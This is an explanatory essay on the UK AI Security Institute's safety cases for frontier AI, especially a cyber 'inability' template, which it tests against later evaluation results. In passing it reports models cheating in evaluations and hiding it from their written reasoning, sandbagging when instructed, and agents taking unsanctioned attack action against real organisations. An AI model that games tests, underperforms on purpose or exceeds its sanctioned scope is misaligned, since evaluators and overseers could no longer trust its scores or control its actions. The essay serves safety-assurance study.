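# Safety cases at the UK AI Security Institute and their relation to formal verification

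## What a safety case is and why the institute began writing them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms, usually before a major decision such as whether to start operating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. Since 2024 it has been working out what a safety case for such a model would have to contain. Its main documents on the subject are partial or hypothetical cases, because researchers do not yet know how to write a complete one for a very capable model.

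The definition behind most of this work comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a chapter of the ministry's online safety manual, quotes Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular application and environment. The restriction to a particular application and environment matters for AI because a developer can switch off a model that it offers only through its own servers, but not one whose files it has published, since anyone may have copied them. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out that publishing the files requires a safety case with more foresight, even if the model is the same.

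*Safety Cases Explained*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a reader about to board a newly built aeroplane. Suppose the manufacturer hands over a folder of test results. The results are useful, but a safety case also requires the manufacturer to define "safe", perhaps as a maximum chance of a fatal crash per flight. The manufacturer would then break the claim that the plane is safe into smaller claims (the wings hold in the worst expected gust, the plane can land on one engine), attach the relevant tests to each, and explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. A sceptical passenger could then object to a specific part of the argument, for instance by pointing out that nobody tested whether the engine survives a bird strike.

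*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), one of the two founding papers on safety cases for AI, lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It insists that the objective concern an outcome rather than a process such as running the best available tests, since a developer can run those tests on a dangerous system. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument convinces a reviewer otherwise. The paper's sample objective treats a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least a thousand people as unacceptable. The other founding paper, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), mentions 0.1% as a possible ceiling on the chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment. Both figures are only illustrations, but they differ by a factor of ten thousand if the deployment lasts a year, which suggests that the threshold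 for "safe enough" is still far from settled.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), recommendations to require them followed a factory explosion in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Before then, safety in such industries had mostly meant following design rules, which critics said gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede in their 2024 paper that there is little empirical evidence of their effectiveness. They add that most practitioners think well of safety cases, but that some critics blame them for false assurance.

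Safety cases may also suit AI less well than they suit other fields. In aviation or nuclear engineering, they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe, while an AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training and its behaviour varies with the prompt. Some safety engineers also object that AI safety cases begin at deployment when they should begin at design.

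### Claims, arguments and evidence

AISI's documents use claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), a notation that the firm Adelard developed for drawing safety cases as diagrams, with a broad claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as any statement in the case that a reader can assess as true or false. The main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation, has more kinds of symbols. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

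Their template supplies the parts for a small example, a single branch of three claims about an AI system and hacking:

1. The system cannot give cyberattackers uplift, meaning an increase in what they are able to do.
2. The system performs poorly at discovering vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers exploit.
3. The system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

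The step from the first claim to the second is a *decomposition*, which divides a broad claim into parts. Discovering vulnerabilities is one of several parts of hacking, and a full diagram would show the others. The step needs a *side-claim*, here that the parts cover everything that matters. The risks also have to be acceptable when added together, since several tolerable risks could add up to an intolerable one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows one exception: a decomposition needs no side-claim if the parts logically imply the whole. For example, if a room has exactly two doors and both are locked, it follows that every door is locked.

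The step from the second claim to the third is a *substitution*. Nobody can observe "performs poorly at discovering vulnerabilities" in general, so the writer replaces it with a similar claim about a particular test. The side-claim here is that the tasks and test conditions represent real hacking well enough. The third claim is specific enough to support directly with *evidence*, in this case the test record, along with a short explanation of why that record is adequate.

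A *defeater* is a possible fact that, if true, would undermine a claim or its evidence. For example, the model might have deliberately done badly on the test, which would make the apprentice comparison worthless. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises another defeater against part of the cyber template, which is that the argument might consider only monetary harm. It would then leave out the terrible damage that an attack on a hospital's computers could do. Gohar and Hunter's *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as typical defeaters. The writer of a safety case should say what has been done about each defeater, or why it is no cause for concern.

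Much of the difficulty in the example is in proving the side-claims. Running the test is easier than showing that it resembles real attacks or that the list of ways to attack is complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), an earlier work on vehicles and similar machines, acknowledges that its diagrams often omit side-claims to save space, though a real application would have to state and justify them. It is therefore worth checking any CAE diagram for missing side-claims.

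### Ways of arguing that an AI system is safe

In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, and AISI has largely kept their scheme.

In an *inability argument*, developers claim that the system is too weak to do the harm, even without safeguards. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone might cause a catastrophe with the system and designs test tasks that any such plan would require. The developers then train the system to perform those tasks. If it still fails, they have a reason to think it is incapable of the harm. However, the red team has to be about as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the system, and those people may build extra software around it that the red team never thought of.

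A *control argument* aims to show that safeguards, such as monitoring or restricted internet access, keep a system safe even if it might be dangerous without them. The red team now attacks with the safeguards on, and the argument rests on the conservative assumption that some users and some models will use the best strategy available to them. AISI has co-written a sketch of this kind for an AI model that its developer does not trust and therefore keeps contained.

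Clymer and colleagues call the third kind of argument *trustworthiness*, while AISI's researchers mostly call it *alignment*. It applies when the system could cause severe harm despite safeguards, and its conclusion is that the system will not do so of its own accord. Good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence for this, because deployment conditions may differ from test conditions, a rare input may trigger behaviour that no tester saw, and a system with bad aims could behave well while waiting for an opportunity. The fourth kind, *deference*, is for systems too complex for people to assess, and relies on AI advisers that have earned trust to vouch for the safety of other systems.

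Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need these arguments in the order given as AI grows more powerful. They also rated sixteen examples on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would extend to very powerful systems, and no example got the top rating on all three.

AISI writes its partial safety cases in two forms. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (a February 2025 post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a *template* as a rough argument that a developer can fill in for a particular system, and a *sketch* as a best guess at how the argument for a particular system would go. The cyber example above comes from a template, and a developer could put its own test results into the boxes today. The debate paper is a sketch, and parts of it depend on research that nobody has done yet. Sketch writers have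 to invent details, which make their work less general but also let critics find flaws in the argument.

### AISI's programme

AISI announced its plans in August 2024 in a short statement, *Safety cases at AISI*, which began from the limits of capability tests. The models of the time lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a test showing this was enough to argue that they did not pose those risks. A test showing that a model has those abilities gives no reason to think it safe, so the developer then needs to argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm or that it would not try.

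That point has arrived sooner for some risks than for others. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. In October it published an investigation into why another model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that reaches its target through software the target relies on. It is no longer safe to assume that models are too weak for their hacking to matter, even if that assumption still holds for the larger risk of losing control of them.

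For stronger models, AISI expected a safety case to combine several sorts of evidence. Empirical, conceptual and mathematical arguments would explain why a safety method works. Failed attempts to break the method would provide negative evidence, but only if the attackers were skilled and had good reason to try. A case would also need facts about the setting, including the company itself. When AISI published the cyber template in November 2024, it called the template a proof of concept and said that a full case, even for a current system, might also have to show a sound safety culture and properly trained staff.

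AISI acknowledged that every known approach to very capable systems depended on open scientific questions, so anyone writing a safety case in 2024 would have to assume the results of experiments that had not been run. Researchers disagreed about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, whether people could use other AI to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and whether stronger verification, including formal proof, could scale to the largest models. It was also unclear how much structure a safety case should have. AISI saw these disagreements as a reason to start early, because a published sketch gives people something specific to dispute. Its alignment team later made this a working method, planning in AISI's May 2025 research agenda to write safety case sketches for promising alignment methods, find the gaps, and turn them into well-defined problems for established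 fields.

*Safety Cases*, published by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues in February 2025, gives the fullest account of what safety cases are for. It proposes them as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and to help companies keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Under these commitments, each company publishes a safety framework, a policy for all its models that sets out which risks it will measure and what it will do about them. A safety case applies the framework to one model and should also explain why following the framework makes that model safe.

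The accompanying post from Buhl and colleagues gives three examples of how safety cases could be used. A developer could write one for an upcoming model to check it against the framework, then ask outsiders to look for flaws in the case. A team deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank could consult a safety case that colleagues keep up to date during development. When someone posts a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) on social media, the response team could check whether the original safety case had accounted for it. In each example, a writer produces the argument, a red team looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker accepts it or sends it back. Buhl and colleagues concede that full and correct safety cases are not yet possible, and that researchers do not know how to specify the top claim or quantify their confidence in an argument.

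Governments could use safety cases as well. In the October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues compare them with specific rules, such as a mandatory list of tests. They think safety cases suit frontier AI better for now because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators, and only a handful of firms would bear the cost. But outsiders can check compliance with a rule more easily than the quality of a long technical argument, and a reviewer who has to use judgement may let a poor case through.

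AISI's 2024 statement already mentions planned collaborations on a more demanding idea, guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues introduced this family of approaches in a 2024 paper. Goemans and colleagues summarise its aim as equipping AI systems with high-assurance, quantitative guarantees of safety. The guarantee would come from a world model (a mathematical description of what the system can affect), a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

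### Proved, measured, judged or assumed

A CAE diagram uses the same kind of oval for every claim, whether the claim rests on a theorem or a hunch. To compare safety cases with one another, or with guaranteed-safe AI, we need to know what each claim rests on. Goemans and colleagues distinguish theoretical evidence such as mathematical proofs, empirical evidence, and subjective evidence such as expert opinion. Some claims have none of these, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls a claim that the writer asserts without justification an assumption, which gives us a fourth label.

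A claim is *proved* if it follows mathematically from stated premises. One such claim concerns debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human or simulated human judgement decides their rewards. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can get correct answers to a very large class of problems, including some whose solutions would take exponentially long just to check. The proof is sound, but real debaters have limits, and Buhl and colleagues say in the debate sketch that it is still unclear whether debate works with such debaters.

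*Measured* claims rest on test results. An example is the claim that a system scored no higher than an apprentice on a set of hacking tasks. Anyone with the model and the tasks could repeat the measurement.

A claim is *judged* if it rests on expert opinion. The cyber template depends on identifying the right ways an attacker might use the system. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to choose these based on earlier research and specialist advice, but no test can show that the resulting list is complete.

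*Assumed* claims have no further support in the argument. One assumption Buhl and colleagues list for the debate sketch is that the human judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that come up.

The labels describe the kind of support a claim has, not how strong that support is. A careful survey of experts can support a claim better than a sloppy test. A claim's label can also change as the developer does more work. For example, the side-claim that the hacking tasks resemble real attacks is "judged" if the developer only consults specialists about it, and becomes at least partly "measured" if the developer runs baseline experiments with people of known skill.

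## The cyber template: arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

When a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, finds few and releases it, the company is implicitly arguing that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in November 2024 to make that argument explicit for hacking, so that critics could see which steps it depends on. They chose hacking because researchers already understood fairly well how attackers work. The template deals only with the decision to release a model. Its main branch runs from a broad claim down to specific ones:

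1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional cyberattacks.
3. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supply.
4. It performs below apprentice level on two sets of test tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
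5. It scored below that level in each way the evaluators ran the tests.
6. The tests drew out the system's full ability.

The sixth is technically a side-claim to the fifth. Without it, a low score might mean only that the testers did a poor job.

### Why "unacceptable" has no number

The first claim is part of an even broader one, that the system is safe overall. Goemans and colleagues include the broader claim only to show where the cyber argument would fit in a full safety case, next to branches on loss of control and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They expect developers to support the side-claim that this breakdown is adequate by relying on outside assessors, including governments, or on hazard analysis methods from engineering.

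Goemans and colleagues deliberately did not put a number on "unacceptable". A month earlier, Buhl and colleagues had used a yearly probability to illustrate their objective, but Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably check a model against such a figure. Test results are also numbers, so a reader who saw them beneath a numerical risk limit would naturally assume someone had calculated one from the other. That would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

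Suppose a model solves 6 of 40 hacking tasks. To estimate the yearly chance of disaster from that score, a developer would need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed with that much help, and how much damage each success would do. If the developer guessed all three, a precise estimate would look more reliable than it was.

The paper acknowledges that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A developer and a regulator could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the template gives them no way to settle it. It takes the acceptable level of risk as given, including any allowance for the system's benefits. As future work, the paper suggests giving each claim a probability instead of treating it as true or false.

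### Conventional and novel attacks

The step from the first claim to the second divides cyberattacks into two kinds. A conventional attack uses well-understood techniques that defenders currently observe, so a developer can list the important ones and test for them. A novel attack would use speculative AI abilities and methods that nobody knows yet. A developer cannot test for those in advance, so the argument covers novel attacks in a separate branch.

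This decomposition needs a side-claim that the two kinds cover every possible attack. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for it because they consider it logically true, since conventional and novel are opposites. It is the only side-claim in the template that they rest on logic, and it holds only if "novel" means "not conventional". Under the definitions in their appendix, a technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used is neither conventional, because nobody currently observes it, nor novel, because it is already known. An easy fix is to define "novel" as everything else, but that moves such techniques into the branch that developers are not planning to test.

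Three kinds of evidence support the claim about novel attacks, which the template labels C2.2:

- The developer monitors how people use the system and what attackers are doing generally, probably with help from specialist firms and government.
- A written protocol commits the developer to revising the safety case if monitoring turns up something new.
- An emergency protocol describes how the developer would take the system offline quickly.

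Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to this part of the template. They point out that C2.2, which they quote as "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. In their field, an argument has to explain why the evidence justifies the claim. They cite C2.2 as a sign that AI researchers have borrowed the notation without its main purpose.

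The objection is right about the structure of C2.2 but slightly unfair to the text, because Goemans and colleagues do give some reasoning in prose. They say that nobody can foresee the relevant attacks, so the developer should watch for them after release and respond. But this supports a different claim, which is at best that the developer would catch new attacks before they did unacceptable harm. It doesn't show that the system poses no risk of them.

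CAE allows evidence to sit directly under a claim, as the test results do at the bottom of this template, but C2.2 is far too broad for that. A better version would first replace C2.2 with a narrower claim, such as "the developer will detect and stop any novel attack before it does unacceptable harm". It would then divide that claim into subclaims about how fast the developer can detect an attack, whether it can switch the system off, and whether it would be willing to.

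Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for C2.2, which they leave to a full safety case. Both would fit well into this version. One is that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, especially if people are running their own copies of an open model. The other is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

Spelling out the missing step also reveals a problem that Feakins and colleagues do not raise. An inability argument is supposed to work without safeguards, but the branch on novel attacks relies on monitoring and emergency shutdown. Both are safeguards under the definition in the template's appendix, which covers technical or social mechanisms for preventing, mitigating or managing risk. The branch is therefore not an inability argument, and it would be more honest to present it as a separate argument about how well the developer responds.

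### Choosing the attacker

On the conventional branch, the next step divides the claim into *risk models*, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from a disgruntled worker with no technical skill to a state that can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. The second tier is the technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security. The next is the cybersecurity apprentice, such as a less skilled hacker for hire, who has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on an attack. Uplift means helping an attacker perform like someone on a higher tier, so a model that let the data analyst hack like an apprentice would fail the third claim.

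Developers do not have to test every combination, but Goemans and colleagues want them to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern anywhere else.

That reasoning works better for people than for AI. Someone who can do the hard parts of a trade can usually do the easy parts. The AI Security Institute's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail the basic tests and still be valuable to a skilled attacker who is stuck on one difficult step.

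A developer can justify its choice of risk models by citing earlier work by recognised experts or by asking outsiders to review its own work. The defeater is that governments keep some attack methods confidential for national security reasons, so a developer might not know what to test for. Working with a national cybersecurity agency would reduce that problem.

Defining uplift by tiers also leaves out volume. A model that let an apprentice attack a hundred companies in the time it used to take to attack one would not count as giving uplift, because the attacker would still be working at apprentice level. The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that it considers only AI that assists a human attacker. It describes AI attacking on its own as speculative. That became less speculative in 2026, when AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned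 action directed at real people and organisations.

### Choosing the tasks

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a data analyst break into a real power grid, so the evaluators use *proxy tasks*, which are feasible to run and should predict performance in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise in which the player breaks into a system to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters. A computer can grade these instantly by checking whether the player has the flag.

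The branch needs two suites of such tasks. The suite on finding vulnerabilities might range from locating a known flaw from a short description to discovering complex flaws that existing software tools would miss. The suite on exploitation covers attacks on websites and operating systems. Each suite has a score that marks apprentice level, and the system has to score below that mark on both suites.

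The tasks must resemble real attacks, and their apprentice score must match what real apprentices can do. The best evidence for the score would come from giving the tasks to technical non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. Expert estimates are a cheaper substitute. Even the experiments are imperfect, since a paid participant may be less determined than a criminal.

For its published baselines, AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others, according to its May post. These times are useful for tracking progress, but they do not directly show what share of the tasks an apprentice would solve.

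Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters at this step. First, because the company wants to release the system, evaluators may be tempted to pick tasks it does badly on. Outside review of the task selection would help. Second, adding up scores on separate tasks may misrepresent what the system can do when it combines skills. A model that is mediocre at both finding flaws and exploiting them might still manage an attack if one ability makes up for the other.

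The template then rests on the assumption, made without evidence, that the tasks and the thresholds are the only two things to check. Its own second defeater makes this doubtful, because every task could be realistic and every threshold well chosen, and the suites could still miss what happens when an attacker strings the steps together. AISI later built tests to address this gap. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that even AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks only test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines.

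### Running the tests

Evaluators can give the tasks to a system in several ways. In a fully automated evaluation, the system works alone. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can offer hints or adjust the surrounding software. In a human uplift experiment, evaluators compare people who try the tasks with the system's help with people who don't have it. AISI has run human uplift experiments in biology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet.

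Uplift experiments come closest to the third claim, but they are expensive and hard to do well. Automated tests are also necessary, because an attacker with some technical skill could turn the model into an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. Expert advice is the evidence that the chosen set-ups suit the risk model, and the paper discusses no defeater for that choice.

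The template's most solid claim is that the system scored below the threshold in a particular set-up. The evidence is the record of the test, with an independent review to catch mistakes.

Such reviews have become more important since 2024. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations attempted it some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) adds that models often did not mention this in their written reasoning, and that staff read the transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so it would usually lead a developer to reject a sound inability argument. That is safer than accepting an unsound one, but cheating still makes the score unreliable.

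### Did the tests draw out the model's full ability?

The more dangerous mistake is to underestimate the system. Goemans and colleagues give two ways this could happen. *Prosaic under-elicitation* means the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw out the system's best performance. *Sandbagging* means the system deliberately performed worse than it could.

The effort required of evaluators depends on the attacker they have in mind. A data analyst will do little beyond ordinary use, but a hostile state might build special tools and retrain the model on secret data. At the most demanding standard, evaluators would refine their prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build a *scaffold* (software that lets the model act as an agent) and fine-tune the model on worked examples, stopping only when further effort yielded little. As evidence of sufficient effort, a developer could show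 that it followed published guidelines, passed an audit, and kept track of the techniques that do best on public leaderboards.

The defeaters are that some people keep their best techniques to themselves and that a state may have better training data than the evaluators. The template addresses both by setting the threshold conservatively, so that a moderate improvement in the real world would not make the system dangerous.

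AISI's later work shows how large these improvements can be. According to the Trends Report, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Scores depend even more on how many *tokens*, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, evaluators let it use on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, reports that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million.

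The template mentions a compute budget only in a definition in its appendix, and its list of techniques for drawing out a model's abilities does not include using more compute. Yet an attacker could easily copy this technique, since it requires no skill and little money. An average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, so the technical non-expert, with a budget of $1,000, could afford about a hundred. An inability argument based on short tests would therefore underestimate what even this weak attacker could do.

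The main evidence against sandbagging comes from fine-tuning. If evaluators train the model on examples of the task done well, a model that was hiding its ability should start to show it. Goemans and colleagues think a scheming model could get around this only through a sudden jump in its abilities, which a developer could look for by tracking how performance grows across a family of models. They also warn that fine-tuning could fail for more ordinary reasons, for example if the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model.

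In 2024 they could add that current models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. That claim is now out of date. By December 2025 AISI had confirmed that models told to underperform can do so subtly, and that its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task. AISI had still not caught any model sandbagging uninstructed during a test. That is some comfort, but the evidence now concerns whether models will do this, which is harder to establish than whether they can.

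Finally, the template assumes that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-performance. The paper offers no evidence for this either. The assumption is fairly safe if "poor elicitation" covers anything the evaluators could have done better, but such a broad definition makes it harder to show that they avoided poor elicitation.

### Could a developer still make this argument?

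The argument no longer holds for leading models, which have now gone well past the threshold in the branch followed here. AISI had expected it to weaken gradually. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the post that accompanied the paper, AISI wrote that confidence should fall as test results approach the thresholds, because doubts about the tests, the thresholds and sandbagging then matter more.

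AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four of the template's tiers, and "apprentice" again means roughly one to three years of experience. The best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and half of them two years later. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed more than 85% of apprentice-level tasks, according to the trade publication UC Today. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. By May, a newer version was solving all six of the longest tasks in the suite on every attempt, even with a low token limit.

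These results make the fourth claim false for such models, which leaves the third claim unsupported. They don't prove the third claim false, because a high score on small, separate puzzles does not show that a data analyst could use the model to break into a water company. But the developer has to rule that out, and the template's test can no longer do so.

AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, are closer to real attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and its newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done. That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery.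 A safety case based on the first version's failure there would have gone out of date within weeks, even though no new model had been released.

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which gives results from a harder range. This simulated network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are within the template's $1,000 budget for a technical non-expert, and the runs took hours or days of the several weeks it allows.

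AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. That matters less here than it would elsewhere, because an inability argument has to hold without safeguards and should be tested without them. The more serious caveats are that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes.

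A developer might try to save the argument by conceding that the model gives uplift to beginners and claiming only that it cannot defeat well-defended targets. Some evidence supports a claim like this. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* evaluation, the model scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation and 52% on evasion, but had no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. This would still be a much weaker safety case than the original, because it would give up the third claim and require someone to decide that all the easier attacks were an acceptable risk. Irregular itself concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems.

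The branch on novel attacks has also become harder to defend. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues noted that no language model release had led to a novel cyberattack. AISI has since observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber ability, and AISI now says its results support that rating for both models. A model can reach this level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets. The rating therefore doesn't prove that the models can invent new kinds of attack, but it makes a claim of "no risk" very hard to sustain.

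The argument may still work for small or old models. It would be most useful for capable models whose files anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards, but it is least likely to work for those models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best such model AISI had tested by July 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as leading closed models from four months earlier. Developers of leading closed models can rely on safeguards instead, as OpenAI has done with Astra.

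### What each claim rests on

Mathematics or logic supports only one claim in the template, and that claim is close to a tautology. Tests support the claims near the bottom. Most of the steps that connect a test score to real-world safety depend on expert judgement, and a few have no support at all. The template is therefore better at stopping a release than at justifying one, because a high score is enough to defeat the argument, while a low score is weak evidence of safety unless the related judgements and assumptions are also right.

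| Claim | Label | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks cover every attack | Proved | The definitions, once "novel" means everything that is not conventional |
| The system scored below apprentice level in a given set-up | Measured | The test record; the claim is now false for leading models |
| The threshold matches what a real apprentice can do | Measured or judged | Experiments with people of known skill, or expert estimates where there are none |
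| The tasks represent real hacking | Mostly judged | Expert opinion, with some support from experiments |
| The evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the system's ability | Mostly judged | Reviews and audits, with some support from fine-tuning results |
| The system did not sandbag | Mostly judged | Fine-tuning results and the absence of known cases, interpreted by experts |
| The developer chose the right risk models and test set-ups | Judged | Earlier research and outside review |
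| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Judged | Monitoring and written protocols, with no explicit argument that they are enough |
| A system that fails at the easiest attacks is no serious concern elsewhere | Assumed | A plausible generalisation from human skill |
| Tasks and thresholds are the only things to check about the tests | Assumed | Nothing further |
| Poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-performance | Assumed | Nothing further |

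## Putting a probability on the cyber argument

Goemans and colleagues suggest that it might help to replace the template's true-or-false claims with probabilities and carry these up the diagram to the top. This would give an estimate of how likely the whole argument is to be right, which sorting the claims by their kind of support does not provide. Developers and governments could then discuss how much confidence a release requires and compare it with the level required in other safety-critical industries.

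### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose an argument has ten claims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. Confidence in the whole argument depends on how the claims are related:

- If they are independent, the developer can multiply the probabilities, and 0.95 to the tenth power is about 60%.
- If no two claims are ever false together, the ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, which leaves 50%.
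- If the claims stand or fall together, confidence in the whole argument is 95%.

If there are 100 equally likely ways the world could be, each of the ten claims is false in five of them. The argument fails in only five if every claim is false in the same five, and in fifty if no two claims are false together. If the claims are independent, their failures overlap somewhat, so the argument fails in about forty. The probability that the argument holds must therefore lie between 50% and 95%, limits known as the Fréchet bounds.

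A CAE diagram doesn't show where the developer's confidence lies between them, because its lines connect claims only to the claims they support. The cyber template's diagram, for example, would be the same whether the claims about its two suites of tasks, on finding vulnerabilities and on exploiting them, tended to fail together or in different situations. A model that sandbags would probably do so on both suites, so the claims would tend to fail together, and multiplying their probabilities would make the developer's confidence look too low. But if the evaluators have a fixed budget, every hour they spend on one suite leaves less for the other. The claims would then tend to fail in different situations, and multiplying would make confidence look too high.

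A missing claim is a more serious problem, because leaving out a necessary claim has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. A developer who overlooked an eleventh independent claim would report a total of 60%, but including that claim at 70% would lower the total to 42% for the same model. The developer can add a side-claim that the list is complete, but someone then has to estimate the probability that nothing is missing. Goemans and colleagues think completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

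### Trying it on novel attacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues wrote for a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, tests the proposal on the cyber template. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and the computer scientist John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In this method, a team builds a logically sound argument, searches for defeaters, and decides whether it can accept the doubts that remain, but assigning probabilities is optional.

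Barrett and colleagues chose the branch on novel attacks and filled in some of the steps missing between its claim and its evidence. One of their new claims is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. They divided it into three parts, each with a side-claim about whether its evidence is reliable:

| Part of the seven-day claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
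|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh number, 80%, is the probability of the side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues invented all seven to illustrate the method. Multiplying them gives 17%. A more cautious rule, the *sum of doubts*, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, as in the worst case of the ten-claim example. Here the doubts total 150%, so the rule gives a confidence of zero.

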